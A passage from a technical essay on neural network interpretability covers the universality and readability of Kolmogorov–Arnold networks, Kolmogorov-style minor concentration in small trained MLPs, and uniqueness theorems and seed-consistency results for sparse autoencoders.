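Being able to read each curve in a KAN is of limited use if the way the curves are connected is too complex to follow. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks* (Ismailov, 2026) considers deep KANs in which every connection carries either a straight-line function or one fixed continuous function σ. It shows that such networks can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded region if and only if σ is not itself a straight line. Much of a KAN's complexity can therefore lie in how its curves are connected, even when the curves themselves are simple.

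If σ is also not a polynomial, five straight-line functions are enough:

0, 1, t, −t and t/2.

ReLU is a suitable σ, so the whole network can be built from six functions. The proof uses them to imitate an ordinary network. To multiply a number by 5/8, for instance, the KAN halves it three times, makes five copies of the result and adds them. A weight of 0.71 is close to 91/128, which takes seven halvings and 91 copies. These operations can approximate any weight as closely as we like. By the universal approximation theorem, ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function on a compact domain, so these KANs can too.

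If σ is a polynomial of degree two or more, the network needs depth. It first combines shifted copies of σ to produce a square, and then multiplies using

fg = ((f + g)² − f² − g²)/2.

The small KAN of Liu and colleagues learned this identity when they trained it to multiply. Repeated multiplication and addition can produce any polynomial, and polynomials can approximate every continuous function.

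A reader could learn the six functions in a minute and still not know what the network computes, because only the wiring distinguishes one target function from another. In Kolmogorov's construction, by contrast, the wiring is fixed and the outer functions contain all the information about f. The amount of information is the same in both cases. A KAN is easy to read only if the function has a short description and training finds it.

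Ismailov also proves that the spline KANs of Liu and colleagues are universal, even with a fixed grid. Their theorem did not prove this, because it assumed that the function being approximated has a smooth representation.

### Choosing functions from a list

Several researchers have tried to make KANs more readable. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Symbolic—KAN* that a deep KAN written out as a formula can be as opaque as an MLP. In their version, each unit applies a function to a weighted sum of its inputs. The function starts as a mixture of candidates from a list, such as a sine or a square, and training gradually concentrates the mixture on one. The user then gets named functions without fitting them to curves afterwards. Such a unit is an ordinary neuron with a choice of activation function, which rather supports Dhiman's description.

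The method worked well for x², where the network kept one linear unit and one squaring unit. Another test used an equation from physics whose solution is sin(πx) sinh(πy). The network's error was 0.11%, compared with 0.27% for an MLP. Of the 23 functions Faroughi and colleagues list for the trained network, 18 are sines, cosines or their hyperbolic counterparts, sinh and cosh. They take this as a sign that the network found the right family of functions, but the evidence is modest because these four were half of the eight functions it could choose from. The network also used about two dozen units for what a person would write as one product.

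Their test with sin³(6x) is more worrying for Uniqueness. When x ranged from −2 to 2, the first layer used one cosine, two exponentials and three squares. With a range of −4 to 4, it used three sines, one cosine and two linear functions. Faroughi and colleagues plausibly attribute the change to the wider range showing more of the function's oscillation. But the formula was the same both times, and someone who saw only the first network would get a misleading idea of the formula's components.

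Other researchers tested whether a KAN relies on the shapes of its curves. They built a forecasting network that adds a KAN's correction to a linear prediction. When they removed the learned splines and kept only the fixed part of each curve, the forecasts got worse. This is good evidence that the splines affect the output, but a curve can do so without corresponding to anything a person would recognise.

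### Are KANs easier to read than MLPs?

Most comparisons between KANs and MLPs measure accuracy, size or training time. To test legibility directly, researchers could train both kinds of network on the same task, let people inspect them, and ask those people to predict how each network responds to new inputs or to the removal of a part.

The closest evidence concerns formulas. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at the National University of Singapore found KANs better than MLPs at tasks related to interpretability, worse at computer vision and audio, and about equal at language processing. On GEOBENCH, which tests how well methods recover formulas from data, a KAN came second to last. Liu and colleagues attribute the low ranking to the KAN's ability to fit functions that have no simple formula. They argue that such benchmarks don't measure one of its strengths, which is that a user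 can inspect the curves and try out guesses.

Tegmark told Quanta that his standard for interpretability is a formula "you can write down on a T-shirt". The physicist Brice Ménard thinks KANs are good at finding such a formula if one exists, but expects this to work mainly for problems with very few variables. Language is probably not one of them. Liu and colleagues have suggested replacing the MLPs in transformers with KANs, and the result in Singapore gives some hope that this wouldn't hurt performance. But a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs would contain 67 million curves, and pruning would have to remove almost all of them before anyone could read the rest.

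## Does ordinary training reproduce the geometry of the proof?

KANs include one-variable curves by design. Freedman proposed looking for Kolmogorov's construction in ordinary networks, which are not designed to contain it. If training produced the construction anyway, the Realisation premise would hold for a decomposition that a theorem guarantees. The functions in the proof are too irregular for a trained network to contain exactly, so he suggested searching for a local pattern that those functions share.

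### Five sums of two inputs

For two variables, Kolmogorov's inner map turns a point (x, y) into five sums. Each sum has a slope in x and a slope in y. The *Jacobian* of the map at that point is the table of these ten slopes, with a row for each sum and a column for each input.

In the earlier example with x = 0.75 and y = 0.45, the addresses in copies 1, 2 and 4 are constant near that point. In copy 3 the address rises by 1 as x crosses a gap of width 0.1, and in copy 5 it rises by 10 as y crosses a gap of the same width.

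| Copy | Slope in x | Slope in y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 |

Three of the five rows are zero, and a different three may be zero at another point. According to Freedman, the finished inner functions keep this pattern of zero rows if we choose Lipschitz ones. With n inputs and m sums, at least m − n rows are zero wherever the slopes exist. The zero rows belong to the proof's good copies.

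A *minor* of size k is the determinant of the table that remains when we keep only k rows and k columns. Minors of size 1 are the slopes. A minor of size 2 has the form ad − bc, and its absolute value measures how much the map stretches a tiny square of inputs when we look at only two of the sums. Of the ten possible pairs of rows, rows 3 and 5 give 10 × 100 − 0 × 0 = 1,000, and the other nine give zero because each includes a row of zeros. Freedman calls this pattern, in which a few minors are large and the rest are close to zero, *minor concentration*.

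Freedman and Mulligan measure it with a *participation ratio*, the sum of the minors' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. The ten minors above give 1,000/1,000 = 1, the lowest possible value. Ten equal minors would give 10/√10, or about 3.16. In general, N equal minors with all others zero give √N, so the square of the ratio is a rough count of how many minors matter.

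*Scale-Agnostic Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Neural Networks* (Vanherreweghe, Freedman and Adams, 2025) uses "participation ratio" for the inverse of this quantity, so concentration raises the ratio in that paper but lowers it in the first.

### "Concepts are gelling"

Freedman conjectures that minors become concentrated in the parts of a network, and at the stages of training, where "concepts are gelling". He imagines a network that analyses a picture of a face. Four neurons that detect lines feed into three neurons, a, b and c. The pair b and c detects noses, and the other two pairs detect eyes and mouths. Each pair has six 2×2 minors, one for each choice of two line neurons. Suppose the six minors for b and c are large and the other twelve are close to zero. Freedman suggests that the lines then form some kind of nose, and that the other pairs do not respond because the lines do not resemble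 an eye or a mouth.

A simpler explanation for the same numbers is that neuron a is not responding to small changes in this input. If all six minors for a and b are zero, rows a and b of the Jacobian are proportional, and the same holds for a and c. But b and c have large minors, so their rows are not proportional to each other, and row a can be proportional to both only if it is zero. Since a zero row accounts for the whole pattern, the pattern is not evidence about noses.

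Freedman calls his example a "story that we might tell" and cautions that minors depend on the choice of axes. A network that sorts pictures of four farm animals may place them at the corners of a tetrahedron, which need not line up with individual neurons. Information spread out like this would be hard to detect in small groups of neurons. Feature superposition would cause the same difficulty, so a network could form a concept without its minors becoming concentrated.

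### Three inputs and 32 neurons

Freedman and Mulligan looked for the pattern in very small MLPs with three inputs, one hidden layer and one output. The hidden layer had 4, 8, 16 or 32 neurons, which used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. For each size they trained four networks, from different random starting points, on each of three targets:

- *xor*, the product sin(πx₁) sin(πx₂) sin(πx₃);
- *linear*, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant;
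- *random*, an unrelated random number for each of the 1,000 training points.

The 32 neurons form 4,960 groups of three, and because there are three inputs, each group has exactly one minor of size 3. Minors are never exactly zero in practice, so Freedman and Mulligan count a minor as zero if it falls below a threshold set from the untrained networks. About 0.03% of minors would fall below this threshold by chance.

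| 32 neurons | Share of target's variation explained | Size-3 minors counted as zero | Size-3 participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | about 0.03% | 27.3 |
| Linear | 100% | 0.03% | 26.6 |
| Random | 2% | 0.05% | 21.0 |
| Xor | 98.5% | 2.07% | 16.2 |
| Kolmogorov's pattern | – | at least 99.98% | 1 |

Training on xor clearly changes the geometry, while training on the linear target hardly changes it. With a looser threshold, which 3% of minors would pass by chance, 12.3% pass after training on xor. The participation ratio of the slopes barely changes, from 6.3 to 6.1, so the effect on this measure appears only when we look at neurons in groups.

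The pattern also depends on how hard the target is. Freedman and Mulligan varied xor by replacing π with λπ. The near-zero rows appeared when λ was between about 0.7 and 1.2, where the function is far from linear but the network can still learn it. During training on the original xor, they appeared once the network accounted for about half of the variation.

The results for the random target fit the conjecture about concepts badly. A list of random numbers contains no concept to learn, and the network accounted for only 2% of it, yet the drop in the network's participation ratio was more than half as large as the drop for xor. When Freedman and Mulligan used all 1,000 examples in every training step instead of 250, the geometry of the network trained on random numbers became almost indistinguishable from that of the xor network.

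They interpret this as a useful inner map that the output layer was too simple to exploit. To test this, they froze the first layer and trained a second small network on its outputs. The second network memorised a noticeable part of the random numbers, but only when the first layer had been trained on all examples at once. It could not predict the numbers for new points, because they were random. This is decent evidence that the pattern can help later layers tell inputs apart. Kolmogorov's inner functions also do this, although they contain no information about the task.

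### Handwritten digits

Vanherreweghe and colleagues looked for the same geometry in networks that classify handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The networks had two hidden layers of 64, 128 or 256 neurons each and reached about 98% accuracy. With 256 neurons per layer, there are more than 200 trillion minors of size 3, so the researchers examined only a sample.

The minors were more concentrated after training than before. The effect was stronger in the first layer than in the second, and stronger in wider networks, although networks of all widths were about equally accurate. It appeared whether the sampled pixels were close together or at least 14 pixels apart. When the researchers randomly shifted the training images by up to four pixels, concentration fell by about 30%, while accuracy fell only from 98% to 96%.

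They see the stronger effect in the first layer as support for the idea that this geometry prepares data for later processing. However, these networks are narrower than the theorem requires. For 784 inputs it needs at least 1,569 sums, and the widest network has 256 neurons. With fewer neurons than inputs, m − n is negative, so the proof no longer guarantees any flat rows. A continuous map from 784 dimensions to 256 must also send some different inputs to the same point, whereas Kolmogorov's inner map always sends different inputs to different points.

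One possible reply is that pictures of digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. A width of 256 neurons would meet the theorem's requirement if they varied in at most 127. But that argument would require measuring slopes along the directions in which digits vary, and Vanherreweghe and colleagues measured them pixel by pixel. They acknowledge that their networks are narrower than the theorem requires.

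Their test of whether the pattern lines up with individual neurons is harder to interpret. It divides the participation ratio after a random rotation by the participation ratio before the rotation. Because they define the participation ratio inversely, alignment should give values below 1, but they treat values above 1 as evidence of alignment. They recommend this measure only as secondary confirmation.

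### A scale from 0 to 1

The highest possible participation ratio depends on the number of neurons, which makes it awkward to compare networks. Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris (2026), in *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons*, rescale it. If PR is Freedman and Mulligan's ratio and N is the number of minors, one of their measures is

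C = 1 − 2 log(PR)/log N.

C equals 0 if all minors have the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. In Freedman and Mulligan's xor networks with 32 neurons, C rose from about 0.22 to 0.34. Fernández and colleagues trained their own networks on the same function, with more examples and a different kind of random initialization. C rose from 0.12 to 0.64 for groups of three neurons, and from 0.26 to 0.47 with eight neurons. The direction of the change is therefore reproducible, but its size depends heavily on the details of training.

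Because the scale is logarithmic, 0.64 is further from Kolmogorov's pattern than it looks. It corresponds to a participation ratio of about 5, or roughly 24 equally large minors instead of the single one in Kolmogorov's pattern. Even when the measure considers only the largest minor, its average never rose above 0.78.

Concentration began to rise before the network had learned anything useful. It peaked at 0.66 after 238 of 500 rounds of training, then declined slightly while accuracy continued to improve. Freedman and Mulligan also saw concentration peak before performance did, and they do not know why.

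### How far the networks are from the construction

With 32 neurons and three inputs, Kolmogorov's pattern requires at least 29 flat neurons at every input. Fernández and colleagues found that an average of 11.4% of neurons were locally inactive at the end of training, or between three and four out of 32. One neuron that was flat at two-ninths of inputs would be enough to produce Freedman and Mulligan's figure of 2.07%, because each neuron belongs to 465 of the 4,960 groups of three, or 9.4%.

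Freedman and Mulligan agree that their figures are well below the ideal, but answer that for their purpose it matters only that the number of near-zero minors is statistically significant. That answer is fair if the question is whether training changes the geometry. But it doesn't show that the network computes its output in Kolmogorov's way, because the proof requires the flat sums to outnumber the others.

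An ordinary hidden layer also cannot copy the inner map exactly. Each row of its Jacobian is a neuron's slope multiplied by its weights, so the row always points in the same direction. In Kolmogorov's map, the row for copy 3 is (10, 0) where x is in a gap and (0, 100) where y is in a gap, which no single neuron can reproduce. These MLPs also just add up the weighted outputs of their neurons, while Kolmogorov's construction does most of its computation in the outer function. In a Harvard CMSA seminar talk, *Adversarial KA* (2025), Dzhenzher raised an open question about the regularity of the outer functions and noted that it bears on whether the theorem applies to neural networks.

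Freedman and Mulligan see another resemblance in the size of the minors. Kolmogorov's original inner functions are too rough to have ordinary slopes, so a network that approached them should develop steeper and steeper slopes. After training on xor, the minor at the 99th percentile was 10⁴⁵ times as large as the one at the 1st, compared with 10⁴ times before training. But the largest minor had grown only about tenfold. A minor of size 3 multiplies three slopes, so each slope only had to roughly double. The range widened mostly because the smallest minors shrank. At an input of −8, GELU's slope has a magnitude of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, and three such slopes multiply to less than 10⁻⁴⁰.

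Zero minors can also come from a quite different decomposition. The xor target is exactly a sum of four waves:

¼[sin π(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) + sin π(x₁ − x₂ + x₃) + sin π(−x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − sin π(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)].

A network could devote eight neurons to each wave, all with parallel weights. Any group containing two parallel neurons has a zero minor, so 59% of the groups would count as zero even if no neuron were flat. The measured rates match neither this arrangement nor Kolmogorov's. The directions of the network's weights would be more informative about how it computes xor than the number of zero minors.

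### Switched-off neurons

A row of the Jacobian can be close to zero for two reasons. The neuron's weights may be negligible, which makes the row close to zero for every input, or the particular input may put the neuron on the flat part of GELU. Only the second case resembles Kolmogorov's map, where different sums are flat at different points.

Freedman and Mulligan checked for this and found almost no neurons that were flat for 99% of inputs in their main experiments. With smaller training batches, however, about 95% or more of the near-zero rows in the random network belonged to dead neurons. Fernández and colleagues found dead neurons on xor even with the original batch size. On average, about 13 of the 32 neurons had negligible weights around when concentration peaked.

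Dead neurons explain only part of that peak. Removing 13 neurons leaves 969 groups of three. If their minors were as unequal as before training, C would rise from 0.12 to about 0.29, well short of 0.66. Differences in slope between the remaining neurons must contribute too, and they have more effect in larger groups because the slopes multiply. If three neurons each have a tenth of the slope of three others, the product of their slopes is a thousandth as large. This partly explains why the pattern strengthens with the size of the minors, which Freedman and Mulligan take as a sign that the pattern is integral to learning.

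Some pairs have minors that nearly vanish although neither neuron is flat. At the strictest threshold, these made up 0.31% of pairs for xor and 0.01% for the linear target. This small effect does involve neurons jointly, but it could mean only that the two neurons have nearly parallel weights.

Neurons that switch off for most inputs are common in networks much larger than the xor networks. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) found them in transformers and simple MLPs, including MLPs trained on random data, and *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency in recent language models. In a ReLU network, a switched-off neuron has a slope of exactly zero, so its row of the Jacobian is all zeros. In the language model T5, skipping these neurons could avoid about 90% of the arithmetic in the second half of each MLP block. If we count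 only zero rows, T5 is much closer to Kolmogorov's pattern than the xor networks are.

*Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains near-zero rows in deep networks under standard training without using Kolmogorov's theorem. Training tends to settle in flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the error. The paper derives an equation in which the share of active neurons equals a measure of flatness divided by a product of the sizes of the layer's inputs and gradients. In its experiments, this product grew faster than the flatness measure during training, so the share of active neurons fell. The equation does not account for every feature of minor concentration.

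### Does the pattern help networks learn?

Freedman and Mulligan report hints that the geometry matters. They found that penalizing it during training could prevent the network from learning. This is the only evidence so far from an intervention, and they give no figures for it.

The penalty may also have prevented learning by making the network nearly linear. Penalizing flat neurons pushes them towards the steep part of GELU, which is almost straight. If every neuron kept the same slope at every input, the network's output would be a linear function, and it could not learn xor. Learning could therefore fail whether or not the network needed anything like Kolmogorov's inner map. A better control would let the slopes vary from input to input and prevent only the concentration of minors.

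Vanherreweghe and colleagues say that the geometry may cause effective learning, learning may cause the geometry, or both. They call moving from correlation to causation the most critical next step and suggest two ways to do it. One is to add terms to the training objective that encourage or discourage the geometry. The other is to train networks on random labels first, to see whether the resulting geometry speeds up learning on real data.

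These experiments would address usefulness, but Freedman's conjecture about concepts needs a further test. No study has yet taken a large minor, identified the neurons involved and shown that they represent something a person would recognise. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) come closer to linking Jacobians with concepts in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, although they were not looking for Kolmogorov's geometry. They replaced the neurons on either side of an MLP layer with learned features, most of which people can interpret, and trained these features so that each output feature depended on only a few input features. The resulting Jacobians were much sparser in trained language models than in copies with randomised weights, so training had produced some structure that the method could detect. But the method itself rewards sparse connections, and it measures slopes between individual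 features rather than minors of larger groups.

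## Features: what theorems about sparse codes guarantee

Farnik and colleagues took their features from sparse autoencoders, which decompose a network's activations instead of the function it computes. Theorems about sparse codes help with that task, unlike Kolmogorov's theorem. Some of them also guarantee that only one decomposition of a given kind exists, which Kolmogorov's theorem never does. These guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data arose, and nobody knows whether a language model's activations satisfy those assumptions.

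### Two hypotheses and a method

According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space. An activation vector x is then roughly a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ.

In these terms, feature superposition means that m is larger than d, the number of dimensions, and sparsity means that most of the strengths are zero at any one time.

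In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested whether training could produce such an arrangement. Their toy network had to compress five features into two numbers and reconstruct all five. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Each active feature therefore leaked into its neighbours, but the network's ReLUs removed most of the leakage. So feature superposition can arise through training, at least when researchers generate the data from features they chose.

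Some properties may not fit the linear picture. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) cites earlier work on the language model GPT-2 in which part of the activations for weekday names forms a circle. The day is then represented by a position on the circle rather than an amount along one direction.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to search for the directions. An encoder scores each direction in a large dictionary for the input x and sets most of the scores to zero; the popular TopK design keeps only the k largest. A decoder then multiplies the chosen directions by their scores and adds them up. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to bring this sum close to x. The term *latent* refers to a dictionary direction together with its score, whether or not it matches a feature of the network. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic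 broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents, many of which responded to something recognisable, such as DNA sequences or legal language.

### Room for many directions

As Elhage and colleagues noted, the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions d. Suppose we choose N directions at random, setting each coordinate to 1/√d or −1/√d by a fair coin toss. The cosine between two of them is an average of d random signs, which is usually close to zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its absolute value exceeds a threshold μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that this happens for at least one pair is less than N²e^(−dμ²/2). If N is at most e^(dμ²/4), this chance is below 1, so there must be a set of N directions whose pairwise cosines all lie between −μ and μ.

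| Dimensions | Cosines up to 0.1 | Cosines up to 0.2 | Cosines up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 6 | 2,164 | 32 million |
| 4,096 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 10⁴⁰ |

With 768 dimensions and an overlap limit of 0.1, the argument guarantees only six directions, although the space has 768 perpendicular ones. The exponential growth helps only in larger spaces or when larger overlaps are allowed. Overlaps also add up. If 40 features of strength 1 are active and each overlaps an inactive feature by 0.1 with a random sign, the inactive feature will typically appear to have a strength of about 0.6.

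These directions exist in every d-dimensional space, including the activation space of an untrained network. They make feature superposition possible, but their existence is not evidence that a network has many features.

### When a code is the only one

Suppose we know the dictionary and want to know which of its directions produced x. The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them cancels out. If x has a code with fewer than half that many active directions, no other code is as sparse. If another were, subtracting one code from the other would give a combination that cancels out and uses fewer directions than the spark, which contradicts the spark's definition. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing*, which applies the theorem to biology, uses the equivalent condition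 that any 2s directions are linearly independent when s are active.

The three colour arrows from the first section have a spark of 3, because any two are independent but equal amounts of all three cancel. The theorem therefore covers only colours with one active primary. Colours in the earlier example could have two, because the amounts could not be negative. With negative amounts, pure red would have a second code made of minus green and minus blue.

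The spark of a large dictionary is hard to compute, so mathematicians often use its *coherence* μ, the largest cosine between any two directions, ignoring signs. If some directions cancel out, the one with the largest coefficient is a sum of the others with coefficients no larger than 1. Each of the others can then account for at most μ of its cosine with itself, which is 1, so there must be at least 1/μ others. This makes the spark at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code with K active directions is unique if

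K < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

*Double-Layer Compressive Sensing Based Efficient DOA Estimation in WSAN*, a paper on locating the source of a signal, uses this condition. For a coherence of 0.1, the limit is 5.5, so the theorem applies to at most five active features.

Sparse autoencoders usually have more than that. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions and 40 active latents. The Welch bound, which *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* gives in its survey of the subject, limits how low the coherence of a dictionary can be. For m directions in d dimensions it is

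√((m − d)/(d(m − 1))),

or about 0.033 here. Even a perfect dictionary of this size would therefore have a guarantee from coherence for at most 15 active latents.

The spark itself can give a much better guarantee. If we choose the directions at random, any 768 of them are almost certainly linearly independent, so the spark is 769 and codes with up to 384 active directions are unique. But this uniqueness holds only for exact reconstructions. If we allow some error, quite different sets of latents may give almost equally good reconstructions.

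### When the dictionary is unknown

Interpretability researchers do not know the dictionary in advance. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that sparse data can determine both the dictionary and the codes. The order of the directions remains arbitrary, and so does their scale, because doubling a direction and halving its coefficients leaves the data unchanged.

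In the easy case, each data point has one active feature, so it lies on one of m lines through the origin. Any other dictionary of m directions that also uses one direction per point must contain the same lines.

With two active features, the points lie on planes instead. The plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 in a line, and that line is the direction of feature 1. If features 1 and 2 always occurred together, only one plane would contain either of them, and any two directions in that plane would fit the points equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, similarly says that without further assumptions, autoencoders cannot reliably separate features that always occur together.

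When k features are active, Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires any 2k directions of the true dictionary to be independent. If they are, k + 1 random examples of every combination of k features are enough for its guarantee. With 4,096 features and 40 active, that comes to about 10⁹⁸ examples. Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Fewer examples than the theorem asks for might be enough, but it does not guarantee this.

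Other papers prove results specifically for autoencoders. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown, provided that each data point contains only a few of them and other conditions hold. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that the best autoencoder is unique and recovers the features completely in the limit where inputs almost never have more than one active feature, but that features can shrink or vanish outside that limit.

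All these theorems assume that the data are sparse combinations of features. If an autoencoder reproduced a huge number of activations exactly with a few latents each, that would be good evidence for the assumption, but real autoencoders leave an error. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments on the small language model Pythia-160M, the standard TopK autoencoder missed about 17% of the activations' squared length.

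### The same data from different variables

Without sparsity, uniqueness fails badly. Suppose a program draws pictures of a disc from two independent numbers, z₁ for its size and z₂ for its brightness, and that both follow the standard bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

This rotates the plane by 45 degrees. For example, z = (1, 2) becomes u = (2.12, 0.71). The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent Gaussians. A second program could take u₁ and u₂, rotate them back and draw the same discs with the same probabilities. Each of its variables mixes size with brightness, and we can't tell from the pictures, however many we have, which program produced them.

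Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that the same problem affects independent variables with non-Gaussian continuous distributions. We can convert each variable to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. If z₁ and z₂ are uniform between 0 and 1, one such rotation turns (0.8, 0.3) into about (0.59, 0.17), and the new variables are again uniform and independent. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models that were meant to separate such variables without labels. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

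Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear functions can always transform variables into independent ones. For example, height and weight are related, but a person's height percentile is independent of their weight percentile among people of the same height. These two numbers determine the person's height and weight exactly. So do their weight percentile and their height percentile among people of the same weight. The two numbers in each pair are independent, and the data give no reason to prefer one pair over the other. As with Kolmogorov's theorem, such a decomposition exists for every dataset, so its existence is not evidence about any particular dataset.

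Sparsity can break this symmetry. If only the first variable is active, a rotation by 45 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71), which has two active variables. The sparse code is better by a criterion we can check. Sparse autoencoders also have linear decoders, which excludes the percentile construction.

But the sparsest code is not always the one we want. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes with six features, so a blue square activates two of them. An autoencoder with nine latents can instead use one for each combination, such as "blue square". Only one latent is then active per input, so this code has a lower sparsity penalty. The six-feature code might score better under a criterion that also penalized the length of the dictionary.

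Even the six directions are not unique if colours and shapes always have strength 1. We can add any vector t to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions, and the nine sums stay the same. Hillar and Sommer's theorem rules out this case because it requires every combination of features, including red with blue, and strengths that vary.

### Different seeds, different latents

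The uniqueness theorems suggest a test. If the activations determine the dictionary and training finds it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of one autoencoder with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding direction of its partner.

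Only 42% of latents were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but some unshared latents were also clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to letters inside longer words.

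These results do not contradict the theorems, which apply to exact reconstructions. Paulo and Belrose attribute them to the training objective, which has many local optima where training can stop. They conclude that the latents are a useful way to divide activation space, but not a list of the features the model uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They began with artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. They used 50,000 examples, and one of Hillar and Sommer's bounds implies that about 45,000 are enough for a 95% chance of a unique answer. A TopK autoencoder recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, while an older design reached only 0.63 on the same data. A training method can therefore miss the answer even when it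 is unique.

When Song, Muhamed and colleagues chose the training settings that made different runs on Pythia-160M agree best, the average cosine between matched latents was 0.80. About 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and a language model usually judged the descriptions of those pairs to be similar in meaning. These results differ from Paulo and Belrose's partly because of the smaller dictionary, the choice of activations and the scoring method. The two teams also disagree about which design is more consistent, since Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than the older design.

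Agreement was lowest for rare latents. The average cosine was 0.96 for latents that fired at least 26,700 times per million tokens and 0.51 for those that fired fewer than about 2.4 times. This matters for safety because a feature connected with a dangerous behaviour may be rare.

Matching dictionaries also do not guarantee matching codes. Nelson and colleagues proved that for some dictionaries, given any continuous sparse encoder, there is another that is just as accurate but activates different latents on some inputs. In practice, they found that two standard TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160M had dictionaries with an average cosine similarity of 0.81 but shared only about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical input.

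Their theorem about when autoencoders do agree has four main conditions:

- the reconstruction error is small;
- latents that occur together, or in any two observed inputs, are nearly perpendicular as a group;
- no two latents always occur together, and none occurs in every input;
- the strengths vary enough within each combination.

Under these conditions, the dictionaries nearly match each other, as do the codes, and the differences shrink to zero as the error does. Unlike Hillar and Sommer's theorem, this theorem requires near-perpendicularity only for combinations that occur, so researchers can estimate it from data.

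Nelson and colleagues then changed the training to suit the theorem. Allowing negative strengths raised the overlap on Pythia-160M from about 23 active latents to 31. Adding a penalty for overlapping directions lowered it to about 28, and a more powerful encoder lowered it to 22, although it gave the lowest reconstruction error. On artificial data with randomly chosen directions, the same encoder made the codes almost identical. They think the remaining obstacle is optimisation. It is also possible that Pythia's activations are not exactly sparse combinations of 4,096 directions, in which case there would be no unique answer.

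Even if runs agreed, that would not show that the method had found the network's features. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, gives the same answer every time unless two directions have equal variance. Few researchers would conclude that these directions are a network's features. Consistency makes results reproducible, but Realisation and Meaning need other evidence.

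### Latents that split and combine

Researchers choose the number of latents, and their choice affects what they find. An earlier team found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger autoencoder, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If larger dictionaries only added detail in this way, the smaller ones would still be correct at a coarser scale.

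Leask and colleagues tested this on eight GPT-2 autoencoders, which ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted single latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Latents with no close match in the smaller autoencoder usually reduced the error, so they carried information that it had missed. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to "make sure".

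Other latents, like the blue square, resembled several smaller ones. To decompose them, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents, using a dictionary of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein split into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

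These decompositions explain only 55% of the variation in the directions. A sparse autoencoder will produce some decomposition of whatever it receives, but these pieces are probably more than an artefact of the second round of training, because they closely resembled the latents of a small autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Leask and colleagues infer that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise researchers to choose a size to suit the task. Their evidence comes from two fairly small language models, and they leave open whether such a list exists.

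### Features in untrained networks

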